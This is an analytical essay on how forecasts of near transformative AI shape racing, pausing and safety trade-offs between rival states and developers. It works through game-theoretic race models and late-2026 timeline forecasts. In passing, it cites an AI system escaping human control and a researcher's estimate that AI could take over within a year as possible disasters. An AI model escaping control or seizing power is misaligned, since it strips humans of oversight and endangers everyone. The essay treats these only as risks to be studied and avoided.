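# How foreseeable timelines of transformative AI affect racing and pausing

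## What it means to see transformative AI coming

Transformative AI means AI whose effects on the economy and on power would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and by the end of 2026 many of the people closest to the work expected it within a few years. When rivals all expect a decisive technology soon, they could race for it or agree on limits first. A state that expects a huge prize in 2028 has a reason to hurry that it would lack if the prize were fifty years away. But it can also see the dangers in advance, and it may find limits easier to accept while nobody yet knows whom those limits will hurt.

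Superintelligence is a stronger notion than transformative AI. It means AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual work, whereas AI could transform an economy without coming near that, for instance by doing ordinary office work very cheaply. Most forecasts connect the two through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that progress speeds up. People use this term in both a strict and a loose sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserved it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and added that no such system existed yet. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied it to AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, which he saw starting across the industry. Some of the disagreement over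 whether self-improvement has begun is therefore only about what the term means.

Rivals are in a race when they develop AI as fast as they can because each fears that the other will get there first. A pause is a halt in advancing the most capable AI systems, for a set time or until a condition is met. Pacing slows capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Amodei, who proposed pacing in September, said explicitly that training and technical progress would continue. In June, Anthropic had already asked for a mechanism through which developers and governments could pause or pace development (Quartz, 2026). Parties to a pause agreement have to define what stops, while parties to a pacing agreement also have to measure how fast everyone is advancing.

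### Date, size, leader and common knowledge

A foreseeable jump is a large gain in capability that rivals expect in advance, with some shared idea of its date, its size and who is likely to get it first. Strategy also depends on whether the jump is what game theorists call common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other expects it, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Rivals can have any one of these four (a shared idea of the date, of the size or of who is likely to be first, or common knowledge) without the others.

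In mathematics, forecasters saw the jump coming but got the date wrong. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, predicted in 2025 that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, in 2030. It scored 94% by September 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his own and other people's predictions against 18 months of events. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world affairs, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers also underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving an open problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Only the heads of AI companies overestimated progress, and not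 by much.

Two governments could also agree on the date and still expect quite different events. In its June post, Anthropic described several futures. In one, progress stalls and firms only absorb the tools they have, but a company of 100 people could still do the work of 1,000. In another, AI does most of the work of AI development while people set directions and judge results, and the same 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000, which is 10 or 100 times as much as in the first. Anthropic has some of the best data in the world, and it thought the stall unlikely but did not rule it out.

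In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) admits to having counted Google DeepMind out and treated AI as a contest between OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's Gemini 4 models then closed most of the visible gap in autumn 2026. Tadepalli grants that Google may still be behind in the models it keeps for internal use. This makes it hard to tell who is leading, because rivals see only each other's products, while unreleased models may decide the contest.

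Common knowledge is the part that outsiders most easily overlook. In the second half of 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR also found that the risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration, according to Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani's Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Outsiders had some evidence of acceleration, since the research group Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), had found strong signs of it in three of four public measures by April. But they could not see how fast Anthropic itself was progressing. Publishing METR's findings only partly solved this problem.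 According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, in order to remove details that could speed up other developers. That precaution is sensible in a race, but it leaves every rival to guess what Anthropic has seen.

Two weeks later, the military trade magazine Defense One ran John Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), with a headline that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. When two governments have both read such a headline, each can assume that the other has too. If they had learned the same thing from secret briefings, neither would know what the other knew.

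### How far apart the forecasts are

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over when a stated AI capability will arrive. People often don't state the capability, which makes forecasts seem to differ more than they do.

Two forecasts from June 2026 are about twenty years apart, but they concern different milestones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that if scaling laws (the pattern by which models gain general ability as their makers use more computing power) held for another year or two, the likely result was "powerful AI", which he describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave median dates of 2050 from its panel of experts and 2047 from its superforecasters, for a much more demanding milestone. The AI system must be on sale and must beat the 90th-percentile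 professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecast date is when more than half of the panel will agree that all this has happened. Amodei's milestone could be reached inside one company, at any price, years before a system on sale met the panel's conditions.

The panel's medians are also conditional on the milestone coming before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Adjusting for this lowers the chance of reaching it by 2050 from 50% to roughly 40%, and the chance of reaching it before 2039 from 25% to about 20%. These figures are approximate because the calculation multiplies medians.

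Newer forecasts give much shorter timelines, mainly because of METR's assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worked out what doubling the pace of AI progress would require. Capability grows through training compute and better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If progress is proportional to the square root of each, labour alone must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher speed, which raises the figure to perhaps ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported about twelve. If better AI then speeds up its own improvement further, naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence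 within a year.

Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, reached a similar conclusion on November 10 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher, so good that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than do without it, will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Halstead had described their timelines as little changed, and even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer. Although they are careful and have a published model, their view of the date shifted by a year or more within one quarter. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows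 that Kokotajlo and Lifland had also moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

Tadepalli thinks the shift went too far. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in compute for experiments, which any sensible company would buy once its researchers became more productive. The self-reports are also suspect. OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies labour about 1.3 times as fast, far short of ten times. The most important objection for strategy is that METR's evidence concerns only AI research, so it shouldn't persuade anyone who doubts that an automated AI researcher would soon master medicine, law or war.

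The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time*, his survey of these reactions. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

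Definitions explain only part of this spread. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would meet the panel's standard for ability, though perhaps not immediately its conditions on price and availability. Yet the AI Futures group gives it at least a 35% chance before 2028, while the panel's experts gave about a 20% chance before 2039. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's findings, and its short-range forecasts were already becoming outdated. The median expert expected AI to handle 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute notes that a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. But most forecasters had expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and they were right. The record supports shorter timelines for AI's abilities in the laboratory better than for its effects on the economy.

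The AI Futures forecast for 2027 is also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing down. Unlike the date of an eclipse, the arrival date of transformative AI depends partly on how rivals respond to the forecast, so a forecaster needs some theory of how they will respond.

### Two games

Game theory describes such a situation by its players, the choices open to each, and their payoffs, which are numbers that show how each player ranks the outcomes. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice, though the outcome may not be good for any of them.

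Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose once between restraint and racing, without seeing the other's choice. If both develop AI carefully, each gets 6. If only one races, it arrives first and gets 9, and the other gets 2. If both race, each can expect 5. Racing also brings a risk of a disaster that harms both equally, such as an AI system escaping human control. Let the risk be 20% if one side races, 30% if both do and zero if neither does, and let *D* be each side's loss from the disaster. The expected payoffs are then 6 each for mutual restraint, 9 − 0.2*D* for a lone racer, 2 − 0.2*D* for the rival left behind, and 5 − 0.3*D* each when both race. The numbers are invented, but the ranking of the payoffs determines what kind of game this is.

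With *D* = 10 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| *D* = 10 | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 0, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 7 by racing and 6 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. The same holds for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 6 if both restrained. Talking does not help, because A would break a promise of restraint even if A were certain that B would keep one.

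Now let the disaster cost twice as much and change nothing else.

| *D* = 20 | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | −2, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −2 | −1, −1 |

This is a trust dilemma, traditionally called the stag hunt. The older name comes from Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave to catch a hare. If the rival shows restraint, racing now yields 5, less than the 6 from mutual restraint, because the lone racer also bears the risk. If the rival races, racing is still better, yielding −1 rather than −2. The game therefore has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At *D* = 20, restraint is the better choice for A if it thinks the probability *p* that B will restrain is above 50%. That threshold is 87.5% at *D*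 = 16 and 20% at *D* = 25.

The change from one game to the other comes at *D* = 15, where the lone racer's payoff falls to 6. Above *D* = 30 restraint becomes the better choice even against a racer, and the dilemma is gone. That upper limit rests on the assumption that a second racer adds to the danger. Many people in AI companies argue that a rival will build the thing anyway, so that their own abstention would save nobody. In the model this amounts to a risk of 20% whether one side races or both do, and then no disaster, however costly, gives A a reason to hold back against a racing B. How much danger the second racer adds is an empirical matter, and a good deal hangs on it. (Rivals who face the same choice again and again can also punish each other later, which opens up further equilibria.)

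News that the jump is near and large can make racing either less or more attractive. It may convince both sides that the disaster would be worse, which raises *D*, or that first place is worth more. If the lone winner's prize rises from 9 to 11 while *D* stays at 20, racing against a restrained rival brings 7 again, more than the 6 from restraint, so the game returns to a prisoner's dilemma.

Both sides can also race when they agree about the danger. Suppose A and B each put the harm from a disaster at 20, but each believes the other puts it at 10. A then expects B to race whatever A does, like a player in the first table, so A's best response is to race too. B reasons the same way. Each ends up with −1 when both could have had 6. Neither misjudged the technology, but each was wrong about the other's estimate of the harm.

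## How rivalry for a near prize lowers safety

In the two games above, racing carried a fixed danger. Real developers also choose how careful to be while they race, for instance how long to test a system before releasing it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a short model of that choice, and much of the later theory of AI races starts from it.

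### Skill, caution and disaster

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's AI runs.

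A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity therefore measures how much better off the first team to arrive is than the second. Capabilities range from 0 to *µ*, and skill matters more when *µ* is larger. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which will often decide the race if *µ* is 1 but seldom if it is 20.

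How much safety two teams give up depends on what they know. Suppose first that neither knows any capability, including its own. In equilibrium both choose the same *s*, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es* and the expected gain is *εes*/*µ*. But in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, disaster is now more likely by *ε*, for an expected loss of *ε*/2. Neither team has reason to change *s* when the gain equals the loss, so *s* = *µ*/(2*e*), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

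Now suppose each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rival's. It wins with probability *x*/*µ*, so the expected loss from a small cut *ε* in safety is *εx*/*µ*. The gain is larger than before, because stronger teams are also more careful. If safety rises with capability at the rate *k*, the cut carries a team past rivals who are up to *ε*/(1 − *k*) more capable. Equating the gain and the loss gives *es*/(1 − *k*) = *x*, and so *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), again up to full safety. Weaker teams therefore take more risk in this equilibrium.

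If both capabilities are public, the leader bases its safety level only on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the rival must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. The two payoffs are equal at *s* = Δ/*e*, which is therefore the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the rival a reason to overtake.

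In an example with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If neither team knows either capability, both choose full safety and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. If both capabilities are public, the leader is only 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. Against a rival with a capability of 0.2, the leader could be completely safe if it knew its lead, but would still run the 25% risk if it knew only its own capability.

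Averaged over all possible capabilities, with *µ* = 2 throughout, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, but adding teams usually raises it. An ignorant team among five would win only a fifth of the time without cutting safety, so it has less to lose from a cut than it would in a race between two, while the gain is the same. If all capabilities are public, having five teams instead of two also shrinks the average gap between first and second from 0.67 to 0.33. The exception is a race where each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the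 risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is less likely to come first out of five.

Information raises the danger because an ignorant team cannot tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only endanger a victory it already had. Teams that learn they are weak or close to their rivals have a reason to gamble. Total ignorance is always safest in this model, but public knowledge is not always the most dangerous. It can be safer than private knowledge when skill and enmity are both low (a 67% risk against 78% with two teams and both *µ* and *e* at 0.5).

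In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to the case of total ignorance, since organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A foreseeable jump ends that ignorance. Developers who can plot their own progress and read an outside assessment of a rival's are closer to the cases on the right of the table.

### A near prize and a distant one

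Armstrong and colleagues' race happens all at once, so their model is the same whether the prize is one year or fifty years away. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that takes a certain number of rounds. In each round, developers also earn ordinary income from the AI they have so far. Safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers avoid that cost and move at a higher speed *v*, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback and lose everything they have earned. A regulator may also catch them in any round, in which case they lose that round's income.

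In the simulation, 100 developers tend to copy whoever earns more. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and conditionally safe ones start safe and then do whatever their rival did last. The final prize is 10,000 and the market is worth 4 per round. If the prize is 100 rounds away, it is worth 100 per round, far more than the market. If it is a million rounds away, it is worth only 0.01 per round, far less than the market. With *v* = 1.5 and a 60% risk of a setback in both cases, unsafe developers take over the population when the prize is near, while safe and conditionally safe ones take over when it is distant.

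When the prize is near, two safe developers share it. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they get there *v* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. Everyone is therefore better off safe if *v*(1 − *p*) < 1, that is, if *p* > 1 − 1/*v*. But safety spreads only if safe developers earn more than unsafe ones. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and practically nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, each multiplied by *v*(1 − *p*). If both kinds of rival are equally common, safety earns more only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

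At *v* = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety voluntarily, so regulation changes nothing. Between 33% and 78%, all developers would do better if everyone were safe, but the unsafe ones win, so regulation helps. Below 33%, regulation does harm because it stops developers from taking risks that pay off on average. With more than two developers, the middle range grows and the range of voluntary safety disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer who wins.

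When the prize is distant, the advice for the middle zone reverses. Developers there act more safely than is best for their joint earnings, so Han and colleagues would encourage speed and monitor less. They conclude that a regulator needs to know only whether the prize is near or far, not its exact date. Under this advice, a government that expected transformative AI in 2060 and now expects it in 2028 would have to reverse its policy.

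However, the advice against regulation depends on a narrow measure of welfare, the developers' average earnings. Han and colleagues checked that their results for a near prize don't change when the racers share a setback, but they don't count harm to people outside the race. If a setback would also hurt the public, restraint is worthwhile at risks much lower than 33%.

### A disaster that spares nobody

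Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the prospect of a disaster, however large, would not necessarily make racers stop. The argument uses real options theory, the branch of finance that puts a value on being able to delay an investment. A firm facing an uncertain and irreversible investment usually gains by waiting, since it avoids a costly mistake and may learn from a rival's. Tan applies this theory to two states close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as people across all cognitive work.

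Suppose two states are competing to deploy AGI, which is worth *V* to the first to deploy it and nothing to the other. Deployment costs *I*. The system is safe with probability *q*, which rises with the time spent on safety research. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state *D*. The leader can expect *qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*, and the follower can expect −(1 − *q*)*D*. The disaster term is the same for both because waiting doesn't protect a state from a disaster the leader causes. The term therefore cancels when a state compares leading with following, and leading is better whenever *qV* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

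For example, let *I* = 10, *q* = 0.8 and *D* = 200. A state prefers leading to following if *V* exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if *V* exceeds 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. At *V* = 40, the leader expects −18 and the follower −40, so each state rushes to lead, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. If *D* doubles to 400, the upper limit rises to 112.5 while the lower limit stays at 12.5. A worse disaster therefore widens the region in which states race against their own interest. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that does not attack avoids the war, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

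The result depends heavily on what happens if a state waits. Tan's follower always faces a rival that deploys at once, with a system exactly as dangerous as the follower's own would have been. This is the familiar claim that a rival will build the system anyway, and under it no disaster gave A a reason to hold back in the earlier game either. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way and the rival's acceleration is the default. If one side's waiting might lead the other to wait too, the comparison would have to include the outcome in which nobody deploys yet and *q* keeps rising, as it does in models where rivals respond to each other.

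Tan also points out that the US and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 just as experts warned of extinction. That fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that both governments had come to value AI more.

The harm from a disaster, *D*, no longer cancels out if each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Leading then brings an extra benefit of *D* times the difference between the two probabilities of safety, so a worse disaster gives each side more reason to race. Suppose a state puts its own chance of a safe system at 80% and its rival's at 70%. In the example this adds 20 to the value of leading, twice the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Both sides can believe at the same time that their own system is safer. Tan therefore expects little from a warning shot, a limited accident that shows how bad things could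 get, because it would raise everyone's estimate of *D* and could speed up a racer who thinks that only its own system is safe.

Tan's two remedies change the payoffs. The first is a deposit that the deployer forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to equal 2*D* to remove the problem entirely. Tan admits nobody could pay that much, but smaller deposits would still help. The second is sharing the prize, which in the example closes the region once the follower is guaranteed 44% of the benefits. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) objects that such remedies need an authority with power over states, which does not exist. It proposes a voluntary scheme that would pay for safety research out of the gains from the race.

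Tan argues that verification has opposite effects at different stages of the race. If monitoring confirms that a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader can stop worrying about losing and spend the time on safety. Near the end, a laggard that learns from the same monitoring that it is about to lose everything may rush out an unsafe system first. Tan therefore wants verification to be combined with a shared prize. Tan makes this part of the argument only in words, because the equations include no uncertainty about the rival's progress. But separate work that does model this uncertainty reaches much the same conclusion.

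### Luck, and the chance to wait

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in score multiplied by a number *m*, called decisiveness. With a lead of 0.3, that chance is 57% at *m* = 1 and 86% at *m* = 6. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the original.

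Luck makes cutting corners less rewarding. In this model, two states that know they are equally capable choose a safety level of *s* = 2/(*me*), capped at full safety (*s* = 1). When *e* = 1, they choose *s* = 0.2 if *m* is 10 and full safety if *m* is 2 or less. In the original model, the same two states would take no precautions.

Whether openness is safer therefore depends on *m*. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, openness is safer, mainly because it stops laggards from taking risks when they have no real chance of winning and stops leaders from fearing rivals who are far behind. In the late 1950s, for instance, the United States wrongly believed that it was well behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles and rushed to build them. By 1961 it had 40 and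 the Soviets had 4. The historical cases are illustrations picked to fit the model, and the paper gives no way to measure *m*.

Foreseeable timelines affect the race through its decisiveness, *m*. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states probably believe *m* to be high when they expect fast progress or feel sure about the main technical facts. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast the remaining time fairly well, and they spent more on speed and relatively less on safety. A clear and near date for transformative AI could have the same effect. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues gave the excitement about language models as an example of hype that might raise the danger needlessly, since the experts they cited thought human-level AI was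 decades away. Experts now forecast much earlier dates, so the paper's warning about decisive races matters more than its warning about hype.

They also consider the case where either state can cause a disaster, not only the winner. If both run risky tests along the way, a state that takes care slows only itself but shares the safety benefit with its rival, so both are less careful. The danger is greatest when the loser's conduct matters as much as the winner's.

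In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), states can wait and learn, an option Tan's racers lack. A state's knowledge has three levels and rises by chance over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the top level of knowledge, deployment is perfectly safe. A deployment may also fail harmlessly, and then the race continues.

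Two of their results contradict what the earlier models suggest. The first is that safer technology can make the race more dangerous. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both sides always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold off on deploying it, and above 20% the leader can too. A safety breakthrough that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely, because it would tempt both sides to stop holding off. Larger improvements reduce the danger. At high enmity, even small ones are more likely to help, because states are then more willing to deploy their most powerful version with or without the improvement.

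The other result is that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A hostile laggard with a fairly good system may deploy it early, since it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, it becomes more careful because it can hope to win with a version it understands. Roughly, a tie is safer when enmity multiplied by the chance that the laggard's weaker system works exceeds a threshold. If the laggard is less hostile or too weak to win by deploying early, it holds back until it catches up, so a clear lead is safer. A leader may also deploy early to end the race before a reckless laggard causes a disaster, which resembles Tan's racer who trusts only its own system.

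When there are several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues count only the least dangerous one, so their figures describe a best case. Even so, their work makes it hard to say in general whether a government should want its lead over a rival to grow or shrink. Lower enmity doesn't raise the danger in any of these models, so reducing it is the safer aim.

### One winner, one finish and a fixed price for safety

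Such risks are worth taking only if the winner gains a great deal over the loser. People who favour racing usually expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that building AGI first would bring this. They also argue that the idea of a race depends on it, because a race needs a finishing line. Nobody describes countries as racing for GDP, for example. If the winner cannot dominate the others, the others can eventually catch up, and losing is much less frightening.

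If they are right, the danger falls but remains. Halving enmity in the two-team example above, with all capabilities public, cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. In the suicide region example, a follower who keeps a quarter of the benefits still races when AGI's value is between 25 and 83, even though deploying it then has a negative expected value. Racers also act on what they expect the winner to get, so they may give up safety in pursuit of a dominance that no one achieves. Companies can catch up for now, as Google largely did with Gemini 4 after Tadepalli had dismissed its chances. But the argument for a decisive lead is about what happens once AI speeds up AI research, so product releases can't show whether it is correct.

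A single decisive finish is also a strong assumption. Han and colleagues concede that AGI will probably need solutions to many separate problems, each with its own race and timescale. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI could cause a catastrophe at many stages, including long after someone has built AGI. A careful winner would then not be enough to ensure safety, since the danger would also depend on what the winner and everyone else did next.

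The amount of safety a team gives up to go faster may also vary. Armstrong and colleagues let a team trade one unit of safety for one unit of speed, and Tan makes safety depend only on the time spent on research. Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs advanced AI, both as something to study and as a source of labour. If so, a year's delay at today's level of capability improves safety less than a year's work with better systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this argument but conclude that racing would make safety research less effective. The argument is a reason to have better systems to study, but not to rush on to more advanced ones once they exist. Armstrong and colleagues note that the trade-off also depends on the kind of technology, and they would steer research towards approaches in which cutting corners on safety gains little.

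All these models also assume that racers respond to the size of the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Every unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of losing everything if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

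The opponent's last move mattered more. In the fullest regressions, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind made more unsafe choices, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first move. Neither analysis was planned in advance, and a laboratory game differs greatly from a contest between states.

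In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models and extended it to as many as five players. The models followed no common strategy, and adding players had no steady effect on how often they chose unsafe development. Some could reproduce the rules but made mistakes in tracking the state of the race or calculating the payoffs, so their play is poor evidence of how people would race.

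## When rivals slow down out of self-interest

People in the two-player race experiment tended to respond to an unsafe move with another. If rivals expect this response, each may stay careful even though it would gain from a single unsafe move. Game theorists study this possibility with the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Retaliation and the last round

Suppose two rivals choose each year whether to race or hold back. Each gets 3 that year if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In any single year, racing is better whatever the rival does. But suppose each side holds back until the other races, and then races forever, a strategy known as the grim trigger. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be what a payoff of 1 next year is worth today. Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − *δ*). Racing brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth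 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Holding back is at least as good when *δ* is 0.5 or more, so the threat of permanent racing can deter rivals who value future payoffs enough.

The threat of retaliation fails if both sides know when the contest will end. Nobody can retaliate after the last year, so both sides race in it. Since each side expects the other to race in the last year anyway, neither is deterred from racing in the year before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so both race from the start.

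Nobody knows the date, which leaves more room for restraint. Suppose the contest may end for good after any year with probability *h*, and that nothing either side did earlier matters once it ends. A payoff a year ahead then counts for *δ*(1 − *h*). With *δ* = 0.9, this falls below 0.5 when *h* exceeds about 44%, and the grim trigger stops working. At that rate the average wait is a little over two years. A rival has much more to lose from retaliation if it expects AI to settle the contest around 2060 than if it expects this next year. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%, a range that includes the threshold. Restraint can fail even when *h* is low today, if both sides know that from some later year the end will be so likely that no threat can deter anyone. Both will race from that year anyway, so the threat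 of retaliation can't deter racing the year before, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier year.

The 44% figure assumes that a cheater enjoys a full year's advantage before the other side responds. If each side could notice and respond within a month, only the risk of an ending within that month would count. An annual risk of 44% is about 5% a month, well below the roughly 50% a month up to which the threat of retaliation would work with the same payoffs. Short timelines therefore undermine retaliation mainly when they are short compared with the detection lag, the time the other side takes to discover a breach.

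The conclusion also changes if racing itself causes the ending, for instance through a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing. With *h* again at 44%, racing is worth 6.02 in either case, while restraint is worth 6.05 if the ending comes regardless and 30 if the contest ends only when somebody races. A forecast that AI will end the contest within two years therefore weakens the case for restraint if the ending comes whatever anyone does, but strengthens it if the ending comes only when somebody races and everyone then loses.

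### When the arrival date enters the choice

This simple repeated game leaves out the prize that the arrival of AI may also bring. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes both a prize and a danger. In each round, two countries choose either a baseline programme or an accelerated one that neglects safety. AGI then arrives with probability *a*, and the country that gets it first receives more than the other. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − *x*. If either country accelerated, both suffer a loss when AGI arrives, *c*, which represents misuse, loss of control or war. In rounds without AGI, both earn ordinary returns from the AI they have.

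*G* is what a country expects to gain when AGI arrives from having accelerated against a baseline rival, before subtracting the cost *c*. It equals (0.5 − *x*) times the difference between the two prizes. A one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma if *G* is greater than *c* and a trust dilemma if *G* is smaller. In the many-round version, each country sticks to one programme until AGI arrives. *K* is the ordinary income a country gives up per round by accelerating, and *K* may be negative. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if *a*(*G* − *c*) is less than (1 − *a*)*K*.

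Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, but their formula gives the opposite result when *c* is larger than *G*. Suppose the prizes are 10 and 2 and *x* is 0.25, so that *G* = 2. If *c* is 1 and accelerating costs a country 0.5 a round in ordinary income, restraint lasts only while the chance of arrival is below one third. If *c* is instead 3 and accelerating brings in an extra 0.5 a round, restraint holds only if the chance of arrival is above one third, because a country that accelerates for short-term profit will soon face the danger. Nearer timelines therefore weaken restraint between countries that care more about the prize, and strengthen it between countries that care more about the danger.

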